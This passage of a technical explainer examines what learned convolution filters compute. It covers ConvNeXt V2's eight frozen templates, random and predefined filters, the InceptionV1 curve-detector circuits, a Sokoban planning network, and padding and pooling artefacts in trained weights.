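where I_n is a modified Bessel function and σ is the width in pixels. For σ = 0.6, this gives the row [0.01, 0.13, 0.72, 0.13, 0.01]. Applying the two-tap difference to it gives [−0.01, −0.12, −0.59, 0.59, 0.12, 0.01], a derivative offset by half a pixel. In two dimensions, they multiply a horizontal row by a vertical one, and each can have its own width.

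| Filter | Model | Width across, down | Channels that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical two-tap difference of a Gaussian | 0.64, 0.58 | 164 |
| 2 | Horizontal two-tap difference | 0.59, 0.64 | 132 |
| 3 | Vertical two-tap difference, offset the other way | 0.69, 0.67 | 211 |
| 4 | Horizontal two-tap difference, offset the other way | 0.76, 0.46 | 167 |
| 5 | Horizontal centred difference | 1.11, 0.95 | 154 |
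| 6 | Vertical centred difference | 0.90, 0.89 | 705 |
| 7 | Sharpening | about 0.66 | 915 |
| 8 | Gaussian | 0.61, 0.60 | 4,176 |

The sharpening model is a single central tap minus about 0.52 times the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The last column gives the number of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny filters closest to each model. About 77% are closest to the Gaussian or the sharpening filter, and the central tap dominates both. In a two-dimensional Gaussian with σ = 0.6, the central tap holds 52% of the weight and its four nearest neighbours hold 37%. So although the window has 49 taps, the templates closest to most filters do little more than copy a pixel and mix in some of its neighbours.

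None of the eight filters is a second derivative. Lindeberg and colleagues point out that a network can build one by subtracting one off-centre difference from the other, since [0, −1, 1] − [−1, 1, 0] = [1, −2, 1]. The result is exact only if two channels hold the same feature map, because a depthwise layer applies each filter to a different channel. They therefore present this ability as a property of the whole set of filters, not of individual ones. They also propose adding a ninth filter for the mixed second derivative (across and down), which such combinations can't produce.

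### Stray weights at the edge

The fitted widths depend heavily on how one treats the small weights far from the centre. The learned Gaussian-like filter's variance, computed the ordinary way from its absolute weights, is about 2.4 in each direction, or a width of 1.54 pixels. Subtracting the filter's background level reduces the width to 0.83. Lindeberg and colleagues then multiply the absolute weights by an idealised filter shape with a width of 1, so that distant weights count for less, and look for the model with the same weighted variance. This gives the width of 0.61 in the table.

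They call the outer weights spurious and expect positive and negative ones to largely cancel in the filter's output. That doesn't happen in the wide horizontal derivative. Here is the middle row of the learned filter, with the fitted model scaled to the same peak:

```
learned   0.20  0.20  0.54  -0.03  -0.53  -0.20  -0.22
model     0.09  0.31  0.54   0     -0.54  -0.31  -0.09
```

The learned filter's leftmost column has only positive weights and its rightmost column only negative ones, so their contributions to the filter's first moment add up. Calculated from the weights that Babaiee and colleagues print, these two columns supply about half of the first moment, and so about half of the filter's response to a steady slope in brightness. In the fitted model they supply about a fifth. The outer weights therefore matter a lot for gradual changes in brightness across an image, even though they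 look minor in a picture of the filter.

The off-centre filters also fit their models imperfectly because their two main taps are far from equal. The next table gives each one's correlation with two simple alternatives, calculated from the printed weights. The smoothed difference uses a width of 0.6 in both directions.

| Filter | Two main taps | Correlation with smoothed two-tap difference | Correlation with a single off-centre tap |
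|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94, −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.85, −0.46 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88, −0.36 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.87, −0.35 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Filter 1 is closer to a single tap, which shifts the image by one pixel, than to a derivative. Filter 4 is about equally close to both. The unequal taps also help explain why Lindeberg and colleagues found that these filters are off centre by 0.6 or 0.7 pixels instead of the 0.5 expected of a two-tap difference. In their measurements, filter 2 also responds to a vertical slope about 29% as strongly as to a horizontal one, although a horizontal derivative should not respond to a vertical slope at all.

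The weights of all eight filters sum to 0, as a derivative filter's must. But the search procedure subtracted the mean from every filter, which guarantees a sum of 0, so this isn't evidence that they are derivatives. The unmodified filters in ConvNeXt V2 provide better evidence. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues found that the sums of filters in the first-derivative clusters were centred on zero, while those of the crosses were much larger.

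### Accuracy with the idealised filters

Lindeberg and colleagues put their models into a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny without retraining it, using the same matching procedure with a scale and an offset. They tried six ways of fitting the widths. The best, which matches the weighted variances, gave an ImageNet accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for the eight learned templates and 83.0% for the original filters. Replacing the templates with formulas therefore lowered accuracy by 11 points. The details that the formulas leave out, including the outer weights and the unequal taps, matter to a network that trained with them.

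The other five methods gave accuracies between 61.0% and 64.0%. Four of these minimised the difference between the model's weights and the learned ones, yet did worse than matching the variances. In one case, letting the horizontal and vertical widths differ lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 62.3%, even though this can only bring the weights closer to the learned ones.

Nearly all of the loss disappears if the rest of the network can adapt. In a second experiment, Lindeberg and colleagues froze the idealised filters and trained all the other weights on ImageNet for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. They ran each version three times:

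| Depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| All 6,624 trained | 82.794 ± 0.091% |
| Eight learned templates, frozen | 82.695 ± 0.021% |
| Eight idealised filters, frozen | 82.545 ± 0.029% |
| Eight idealised shapes, trainable widths | 82.609 ± 0.055% |

Three runs are too few to tell the frozen learned templates apart from fully trained filters. The idealised filters are reliably worse, but only by a quarter of a point.

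Two features of the set-up make this less surprising than it sounds. First, apart from the depthwise filters, the frozen-filter networks started with weights from a network pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Second, Lindeberg and colleagues chose which of the eight filters each channel should get by classifying the filters of a fully trained network, so the frozen network inherited information about where each kind of filter belongs. Assigning the same eight filters to channels at random would show how much this information helped.

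The quarter-point difference also has to be compared with how much depthwise filters affect ImageNet accuracy in general. In RepLKNet, enlarging the windows from 3×3 to as large as 31×31 changed accuracy by less than a point. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the depthwise filters hold only a little over 1% of the weights, and nearly all the other weights remained trainable.

When the widths were trainable, the wide derivatives shrank. The horizontal derivative's average width fell from 1.11 to about 0.63 horizontally and from 0.95 to 0.68 vertically, close to the off-centre differences, whose averages were between 0.50 and 0.55. Lindeberg and colleagues had suggested that networks built from Gaussian derivatives might benefit from two widths per layer. This result gives that idea little support, at least for derivatives, although the Gaussian filters ended up with a broad range of widths.

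### Other networks and smaller datasets

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* reports frozen-filter training on more networks, although with only one run each. Babaiee and colleagues froze the eight learned templates and trained everything else, plus an offset for each filter:

| Network | All filters trained | All filters trained, with pre-training | Eight frozen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
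| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | – | 81.8% |

Adding an offset to every tap is equivalent to adding a ninth filter, a flat 7×7 average whose strength each channel can learn, though the researchers treat the offset as a bias. The weights of each of the eight templates sum to 0, so without the offset none of them would pass on the brightness of a uniform area.

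They also argue that the scale a needs no separate weight, since the next pointwise layer can absorb it. This is only approximately true in ConvNeXt, which normalises all the channels together at each position before that layer, so changing the scale of one channel affects the others.

On smaller datasets, the frozen templates often did better than trained filters. The table gives accuracies for ConvNeXt Femto, a small version of the original ConvNeXt:

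| Dataset | Training images | Filters trained on the dataset | Filters taken from an ImageNet model | Eight frozen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 3,680 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |

The eight templates helped most on the two smallest datasets and slightly lowered accuracy on the largest. They gave the same advantage on Pets and Flowers in three other sizes of ConvNeXt. A few thousand images are probably not enough to train good filters from random starting weights, so any reasonable set of fixed filters may do better. The eight templates also came from networks trained on ImageNet, so using them is a form of transfer. Their advantage over the full set of ImageNet filters is harder to explain, but those filters may contain details that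 suit only the channels of their original network.

### Predefined and random filters in ordinary convolutions

Ordinary convolutions are harder to simplify this way because they filter and mix channels in a single step. One approach replaces such a layer with a few fixed filters followed by a learned pointwise convolution, which in effect makes the network depthwise-separable.

Christoph Linse, Erhardt Barth and Thomas Martinetz did this in 2023 with a pool of 16 predefined filters, training only the pointwise weights with the filters held constant. Their networks learned to classify images in several standard datasets. In a 2024 follow-up, Linse and colleagues used fixed 3×3 edge and line filters, followed by a ReLU and the pointwise layer. On four datasets of closely related categories with few training images, accuracy was 5 to 11 percentage points higher than with ordinary layers and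 the same number of trainable weights. This agrees with the gains on Pets and Flowers, which a different group found using different filters.

Linse and colleagues also found that nine or more filters worked best, but that the number of dimensions the filters spanned mattered little. This makes sense if a ReLU follows immediately, since an edge filter and its negative span only one dimension but give different outputs after the ReLU.

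In 2023, Gavrikov and Keuper froze the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the other weights, including the pointwise convolutions that combine the filters' outputs. Some networks became more accurate than with ordinary training, and with enough combinations the method gave high accuracy on both CIFAR and ImageNet. Learning the filters helped only slightly for 3×3 windows, but it helped more as the windows got larger.

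Two random two-tap filters, [0.3, 0.8] and [−0.5, 0.4], show why random filters can work. Neither is a derivative filter, but 0.19 times the first plus 2.12 times the second gives about [−1, 1], which is. Similarly, a weighted sum of nine random 3×3 filters applied to the same feature map can almost always produce any 3×3 filter. A 7×7 window needs 49 filters, which may partly explain why learning the filters helps more when windows are large.

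### Average and gradient components

*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025) keeps the layers of ordinary networks but restricts the shapes their filters can take. It describes each 3×3 filter using the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. For length three, the transform uses the rows [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, −1] and [1, −2, 1]. Writing each of the three as a column and multiplying it by each row gives nine 3×3 patterns, and every 3×3 filter is a weighted sum of these patterns.

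The three lowest-frequency patterns are a flat average, a horizontal gradient and a vertical gradient. Apart from the sign, the gradients are the two Prewitt filters. A filter that combines only these three patterns has weights of the form p + q·i + r·j, where i and j give each weight's position relative to the centre. Its nine weights therefore lie on a plane and are determined by three numbers, p, q and r.

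In VGG16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, these three patterns account for most of the filters' squared weights, compared with a third in random filters. An earlier principal component analysis of VGG16's filters, which Frija-Altarac and Toews cite, also found three leading patterns that look like an average and two gradients. To test whether a network needs the other six, Frija-Altarac and Toews trained VGG16 and a small ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100. They allowed between one and nine patterns and trained their coefficients along with the rest of the network:

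| Patterns allowed | VGG16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average only) | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| 3 (average and gradients) | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| 6 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| 9 (ordinary filters) | 73.0% | 68.1% |

They report that networks with three patterns reach 91% and 92% of the full accuracy. For VGG16, this means a loss of 6.4 points and nearly a quarter more errors. The loss is much larger than in the frozen-filter experiments with ConvNeXt V2, even though the coefficients of the three patterns were trainable in every filter. These runs add patterns in order of frequency, so they don't separate the value of the average and the gradients from the effect of having fewer free weights.

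ResNet-20 did better than VGG16 with only averaging filters, although it is less accurate with ordinary ones. This may be because its shortcuts carry an unblurred copy of the feature map past the averaging filters, and subtracting a blurred map from an unblurred one brings out edges.

Frija-Altarac and Toews also studied how the two kinds of pattern act when followed by a ReLU. When a two-tap difference acts on a single bright pixel, the ReLU removes the negative half of the response, leaving one bright pixel that has moved. They applied mixtures of the average and the horizontal gradient to a single pixel ten times, each time followed by a ReLU. When the gradient made up 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the squared weights, the centre of the result moved by 0, 4.7, 7.7, 8.9 and 10 pixels respectively. Without the ReLU, the pure gradient did not move the centre. On a larger disk, the pure gradient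 with the ReLU moved only the right-hand edge and erased the interior.

They suggest that gradients cause the effective receptive field to grow during training, because they move information across the image faster than averaging spreads it. However, the demonstrations use a single channel. In a real network, the layer adds the outputs of many filters before the ReLU, so movements in different directions may cancel.

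### Do the two sets of simple filters agree?

The average and the gradients are a different set of simple filters from the eight in ConvNeXt V2. Together they capture all of a Prewitt filter and 89% of the squared weights of a Sobel filter. They capture only 11% of a single central tap and none of the five-point Laplacian. Filters dominated by the central tap are by far the most common kind in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, so a network restricted to averages and gradients could represent first derivatives well but would represent most of ConvNeXt V2's filters very poorly.

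The contrast may come from how many filters act on each input channel. A depthwise filter is the only one acting on its channel in that layer, so it has to preserve any information later layers need, and a large central tap does this. In an ordinary layer, each input channel passes through a separate filter for every output channel, so some filters can blur or differentiate while others keep the detail. Whatever the cause, the evidence does not support a single small set of filters that suits all convolutional networks.

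### What the other layers contribute

Good accuracy with frozen filters doesn't show that learned filters perform the same operations as the frozen ones. Random 3×3 filters perform no useful operation by themselves, but the pointwise layers can combine them into filters that do. The pointwise layers in ConvNeXt V2 can also combine the eight templates if several channels hold the same map. Combining eight templates this way produces only a small part of the 49-dimensional space of 7×7 filters, but further layers extend the range.

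Replacing filters without retraining gives stronger evidence about what the learned filters do, because the other layers can't adapt. The results are less striking in this case. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, using the eight learned templates lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and using their idealised versions lowers it by about 17. Even then, each filter keeps its own scale and offset, which preserves some of the learned information.

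Most of the evidence for the eight filters comes from one group of researchers and one family of networks. Babaiee and Kiasari co-wrote all three studies, and the search used ConvNeXt V2. The templates also work in HorNet, but like ConvNeXt V2 it is a recent network with 7×7 depthwise filters trained on ImageNet. ConvMixer would be a harder test, because the original clustering matched little more than half of its filters. All the replacement experiments measured image classification, and results from RepLKNet suggest that segmentation depends more on the spatial filters than classification does.

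Asher Trockman, Devin Willmott and Zico Kolter independently found strong regularities in the depthwise filters of ConvMixer and ConvNeXt. They studied how the weights at different positions vary together, instead of sorting the filters into shapes. When they used random filters with similar covariance as starting weights, accuracy was higher than with ordinary random starts. In some cases the improvement remained even when they never trained the depthwise filters.

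Those filters were random apart from their covariance, so a network's performance may depend more on filters having roughly the right smoothness and extent than on eight particular shapes. Babaiee and colleagues tested random filters that were not smooth, and did not retrain the network with them. Training ConvNeXt V2 around eight frozen random filters with a realistic covariance would help to show whether the particular shapes matter beyond their smoothness and extent.

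## What can a kernel's appearance tell us about what a network computes?

A picture of a filter is most informative when the filter acts directly on pixels. Among all patches with the same sum of squares, the one that gives the largest output is a scaled copy of the filter (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So if we combine the red, green and blue filters of a first-layer kernel tensor into a colour image, we see the patch that gives the largest output. Many of these images show a light stripe beside a dark one, and researchers widely agree that such kernels detect edges.

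Filters in deeper layers act on channels instead of pixels, so a picture of their weights means little until we know what those channels contain. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, therefore describes reverse-engineering a network as two steps, first understanding the neurons (here, channels) and then the weights that connect them. He and his colleagues in the Circuits project at OpenAI tried to do both for InceptionV1.

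### How the Circuits researchers read deeper layers

The researchers began by working out what each channel responds to. One method, feature visualisation, starts from a random image and changes its pixels in small gradient steps until the channel responds strongly. They also looked at the photographs that activated each channel most strongly. In 2020, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and about 80% of the neurons in the early layers.

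*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the resulting labels to the variable names a programmer assigns when working out what a compiled program does. Once the channels have names, we can interpret the filters between them. For example, the weights leading into a car detector favour windows in the upper part of the grid and wheels in the lower part.

A deep kernel tensor can contain hundreds of filters, too many to inspect one by one. Voss and colleagues condense them using a form of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the weights as

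W(x, y, c) ≈ S₁(x, y)·A₁(c) + S₂(x, y)·A₂(c) + S₃(x, y)·A₃(c)

Each S is a spatial pattern, and each A gives that pattern's strength in each input channel c. Drawing the three patterns in red, green and blue gives one picture per kernel tensor. The method also works on several kernel tensors together. For example, InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. Two factors, one for high frequencies and one for low, explain much of the weights of six of these detectors.

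To follow a feature across more than one layer, the researchers multiply the weights of successive layers, usually ignoring the ReLUs between them, to get expanded weights. If p_c is the filter from an input to intermediate channel c, and q_c is the filter from c to the output, the expanded filter is the sum of q_c p_c over all c, with each product taken by the polynomial rule for stacked filters. In one case, the expanded weights showed that a group of colour-related detectors jointly respond to the absence of colour at the centre of a patch.

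Expanded weights leave out the ReLU, so they can be badly misleading when it affects the result. For example, adding the ReLU outputs of the opposite filters [−1, 1] and [1, −1] marks both edges of a bright strip, but the expanded filter is [−1, 1] + [1, −1] = [0, 0], so its picture is blank. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to a change from fine to smooth texture in either direction. The expanded weights for the two directions cancel.

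### Curve detectors, found and rebuilt

The project's most thorough test was of ten channels in layer 3b that seemed to detect curves, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines what they respond to, focusing mainly on one channel, 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activated this channel most strongly were of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector.

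Without seeing the channel's responses, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without curves. Strong responses came almost entirely from curves, but strong responses were rare. When responses were weighted by how often they occur, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's total activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, because further visualisations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But the network itself generates those visualisations, so they are not an independent check.

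Drawn curves gave clearer results, raising the response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Rotating a curve made one channel's response fade as the next one's grew, and rounding off a sharp angle made the response stronger. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the channels are less reliable than the name "curve detector" suggests.

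*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds these detectors and then reproduces them by hand. Edge filters feed line detectors, both feed small curve detectors, and those feed larger ones. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape that the next channel detects. The channels come in rotated copies, so a rule for one orientation can supply the weights for the others. A short Python program used such rules to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, about 50,000 parameters in all, without copying the trained values.

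The researchers then tested both sets of detectors on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the handmade ones responded much like the originals. This is strong evidence that the mechanism they described is enough to detect drawn curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else with those weights, because the handmade detectors work less well on colour and texture. The role of the many small weights also remains unexplained.

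Another test is to change the trained network and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made InceptionV1 misclassify animals facing right.

### Reading a planner from its kernels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar analysis of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each and runs all three layers three times before every move. Most of its spatial filters are 3×3.

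The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them hold planned routes. In a channel for moving boxes to the right, for example, a strong value on a square means that a box there will later move right. Once they knew what the channels represented, they could interpret many of the kernels. Some kernels carry a channel's activity one square further along its own direction, which extends the route. Weaker ones pass activity to channels for other directions, which produces turns. Negative weights between directions let the strongest option on a square suppress the others.

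These readings lead to predictions, and the researchers tested several:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 route channels remember between moves | 57.6% drop in the rate of solved puzzles |
| Do the same to 37 randomly chosen route channels | 41.3% drop |
| Do the same to the 37 other channels | 10.5% drop |
| Rewrite the box-movement channels to call for a different move | The network makes that move in 86.3% of cases |

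They also used the kernels to predict a mistake. The kernels extend routes square by square, so the network should choose the route that connects first, even if it is longer. The researchers started the network with two partial routes, each two squares short of the target. It chose the route with 13 squares over the one with 7. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

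On boards much larger than the 10×10 training boards, the routes faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag puzzles up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. (The main text gives a factor of 1.4, but the appendix describes chaotic activity on a large board at that strength.) Strengthening only the kernels of the route channels worked less well, which suggests that the other channels also contribute to planning in ways the account leaves out.

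The clear patterns in the paper's diagrams are averages over many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues note that most individual kernels don't match the ideal pattern, although many are shifted versions of it or have a square or two added. Looking at a single kernel would therefore often have led to the wrong conclusion. The researchers also had no label for 21 of the channels and couldn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

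### Different weights, similar responses

Like the shifted single taps [1, 0] and [0, 1], two derivative filters can have quite different weights and still give similar outputs. The centred derivative [0, −1/2, 0, 1/2, 0] has its weight next to the middle, while the ramp [−2, −1, 0, 1, 2]/10, the least noisy five-tap derivative, has most of its weight at the edges. Their cosine similarity is only 0.45. Their gains on a sine wave of frequency ω are sin ω and (sin ω + 2 sin 2ω)/5, which gives:

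| | 0.2 radians per pixel | π/2 radians per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0.200 | 1.571 |
| Centred filter | 0.199 | 1.000 |
| Ramp | 0.196 | 0.200 |

The two filters are almost interchangeable at the lower frequency, which has a wavelength of about 31 pixels, but at a wavelength of 4 pixels the centred filter responds five times as strongly as the other. Whether they perform the same operation therefore depends on which frequencies the images contain.

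If the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two filters' outputs equals the cosine similarity of their weights. If the pixels are correlated as in the weight-decay example, where neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the outputs of the centred filter and the ramp have a correlation of 0.81. Cosine similarity counts fine detail as much as gradual changes, although gradual changes make up most of a typical image.

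### Unknown inputs

The Sokoban network shows how easily we can misread a deeper filter. Many of its channels store their maps one square too high or too far left. A filter with one large off-centre weight might therefore move information across the board, or it might only line up two maps stored a square apart. Taufeeque and colleagues measured each channel's offset and corrected for it before comparing kernels. In some channels, negative values also indicate that a feature is present, so a negative weight can pass on a positive signal.

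A channel may not correspond to a single feature. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and a filter attached to such a channel has no single meaning. A feature can also be spread over several channels. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers. These are auxiliary networks that describe each set of activations as a combination of a few learned features. Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known orientations, and the autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Inspecting one channel at a time had therefore missed some features, even in the most closely studied layers of InceptionV1.

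In related work on vision transformers, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses learned features to extract a graph of concepts from the weights. But a large weight matters only if its input is active when the network runs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in a language model whose strongest direct links came from words such as "Penh" and "Gaulle", which had nothing to do with its behaviour. In the example the paper traces, strong input from another feature activated it.

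### Changing the weights without changing the function

We can also change a network's weights without changing its output. For any positive number s, ReLU(s·x) = s·ReLU(x), so if we multiply a channel's incoming weights and bias by s and divide its outgoing weights by s, the two changes cancel.

We can rescale the first filter of the smallest Game of Life network this way. With s = 0.1, its neighbour weights fall from 1 to 0.1, its centre weight becomes 0.01, its bias becomes −0.3 and its outgoing weight goes from −10 to −100. The filter now looks faint beside the second filter, whose weights are all 1, but the network still computes the Game of Life without error.

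Voss and colleagues usually decide which connections to draw by picking the largest weights, a common shortcut. But rescaling an input channel changes the size of every filter attached to it, so even filters within the same kernel tensor aren't directly comparable. Multiplying each filter by the standard deviation of its input channel makes them comparable, since the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the filter shrinks. Weight decay removes some of the freedom to rescale channels, because the penalty is smallest when a channel's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares.

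Rescaling preserves each filter's shape, but mixing channels can change it, as with the unconstrained filters in PDE-Net. If there is no ReLU between two layers, the second can undo any reversible mixing by the first. The Sokoban network begins with two such layers, each with 4×4 filters, so their individual filters have no fixed meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied them with the 3×3 filters that follow to get 9×9 filters that act directly on the image. In this case the expanded weights are exact except near the border, and they show patterns that start routes next to boxes and targets.

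### Marks left by padding and pooling

Some patterns in trained weights come from how the network handles image borders. Suppose a 3×3 filter moves two pixels at a time across an image eight pixels wide, with one column of zeros added on each side. With the pixels numbered 0 to 7, the windows cover positions −1 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. The first window includes the zeros on the left, but no window reaches those on the right. If the image is one pixel wider, a fifth window covers positions 7 to 9 and includes the zeros on the right.

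Many ImageNet classifiers use padding unevenly. They halve the feature map five times, and with the usual input of 224×224 pixels, each halving uses the padding only at the top and left. In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged the 3×3 filters in each layer of three ResNets and found that some of the averages were lopsided, especially near the layers that halve the map. They then retrained the networks at 225×225 by adding a line of constant pixels, which carried no image information. The asymmetry largely disappeared, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five networks they tested. Someone who saw only the original filters might have thought they were tuned to certain edges.

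Padding can also affect what a network detects. Alsallakh and colleagues studied a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame but missed it in the next, although it was clearly visible. When they fed the network a blank image, bands appeared in its feature maps. The missed light had fallen on one of these bands, where its detection score was only 7%. Moving the image up or down made the light detectable again.

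Pooling has a more visible effect on kernels. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Weight Banding* that NMF pictures of the last convolutional layer in several ImageNet classifiers consist almost entirely of horizontal stripes. Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, discarding all information about position. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

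They tested this by training variants of a small network. Without global pooling, the stripes disappeared. When they pooled only along rows, which keeps vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but, to their surprise, appeared in the one before it. Rotating all the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical. So the stripes depend on the images as well as the pooling, probably because photographs differ more from top to bottom than from left to right. Removing the pooling also eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, but not in VGG19, so they must have another cause too.

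### From a picture to a test

A filter's appearance can suggest what it does, and we can test the suggestion in five steps. One example is the five-tap filter [−0.04, −0.47, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14], which gradient descent reached from a random start when the training signals were straight lines. It doesn't look much like any of the standard derivative filters.

We first compute the kernel's moments. Its weights sum to 0 and its first moment is 1, so it acts as a first derivative, though only on smooth signals. Its second moment is 0.10, so it adds only a little of the second derivative. The moments don't show whether later layers use the result. A trained filter's weights usually don't sum to exactly zero, so we have to compare how much the sum and the first moment contribute at the input's typical brightness and slope. If the sum is 0.02 and the first moment is 1, then in an area with brightness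 100 and a slope of 2 per pixel, the sum contributes 0.02·100 = 2 and the first moment contributes 1·2 = 2, so the filter responds as much to brightness as to slope there.

The second step is to compare the filter's responses with those of simpler filters on the inputs that its channel actually receives. The table uses pixels with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours in place of real inputs. It gives how much of the trained filter's squared weights, and of the variance in its output, each candidate can reproduce with the best choice of scale:

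| Candidate | Squared weights | Output variance |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, +1] on the second and third taps | 72% | 68% |
| [−1/2, 0, +1/2] in the middle | 66% | 88% |
| [−2, −1, 0, 1, 2]/10 | 32% | 78% |

On these inputs, the centred difference is the best match and the ramp also does better than the two-tap difference, although judging by the weights we would choose the two-tap difference and dismiss the ramp. A good match shows that two filters do similar things to typical inputs, but the remaining 12% may still matter because a network may depend on rare details. In an ordinary convolution, we should also compare the sums over all input channels, because a small error in one filter can be large relative to the sum if the terms mostly cancel.

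Next we substitute the simpler filter, as Lindeberg and colleagues did with their eight idealised filters, and leave the rest of the network unchanged so that it can't adapt. We choose the scale that best reproduces the old output, which is 0.80 for the centred difference in this example. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) classifies replacing a computation with another linear one as a soft intervention, and setting a neuron to zero as a hard one. Replacing a filter with a derivative tests whether the network depends on anything from the filter besides that derivative, while setting it to zero only tests whether the network depends on the filter at all.

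We then measure how much the network's output changes, and compare that with the change from removing the filter. Suppose accuracy is 80.0% with the original filter and 79.8% without it. We then learn almost nothing from a substitute that gives 79.9%, because the network barely uses the filter on that test. Changes in the scores for individual images are a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Replacing similar filters together also helps, because one near-copy may make up for changes to another.

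Other interventions can show whether a channel affects the prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes activation patching, which copies activations recorded for one input into the network's run on another. If the prediction changes, the network uses those activations, but the test doesn't identify the operation that produced them. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and Liu (2026) separate a neuron's activity from its contribution to the output. They found that, in image classifiers, contributions revealed causal processes that activity alone did not. So a filter may have little influence on the classification even if its output closely resembles an edge map.

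The last step is to train the network again from different random weights. In the five-tap example, the average over many runs would approach the ramp, because the random parts cancel. In a real network, the same feature may be in a different channel each time, so we have to match channels by their responses before comparing filters. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for four more Sokoban networks, labeling the channels automatically. The averaged kernels that extend routes appeared in all four, and most also had the pattern of suppression between directions.

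Patterns that recur are unlikely to be left over from the random initialization, but they need not reflect the images. The stripes from pooling and the lopsided filters from padding also recur. To find the cause, we have to retrain the network with one change, such as rotating the images, altering the pooling layer or making the input one pixel wider or narrower.
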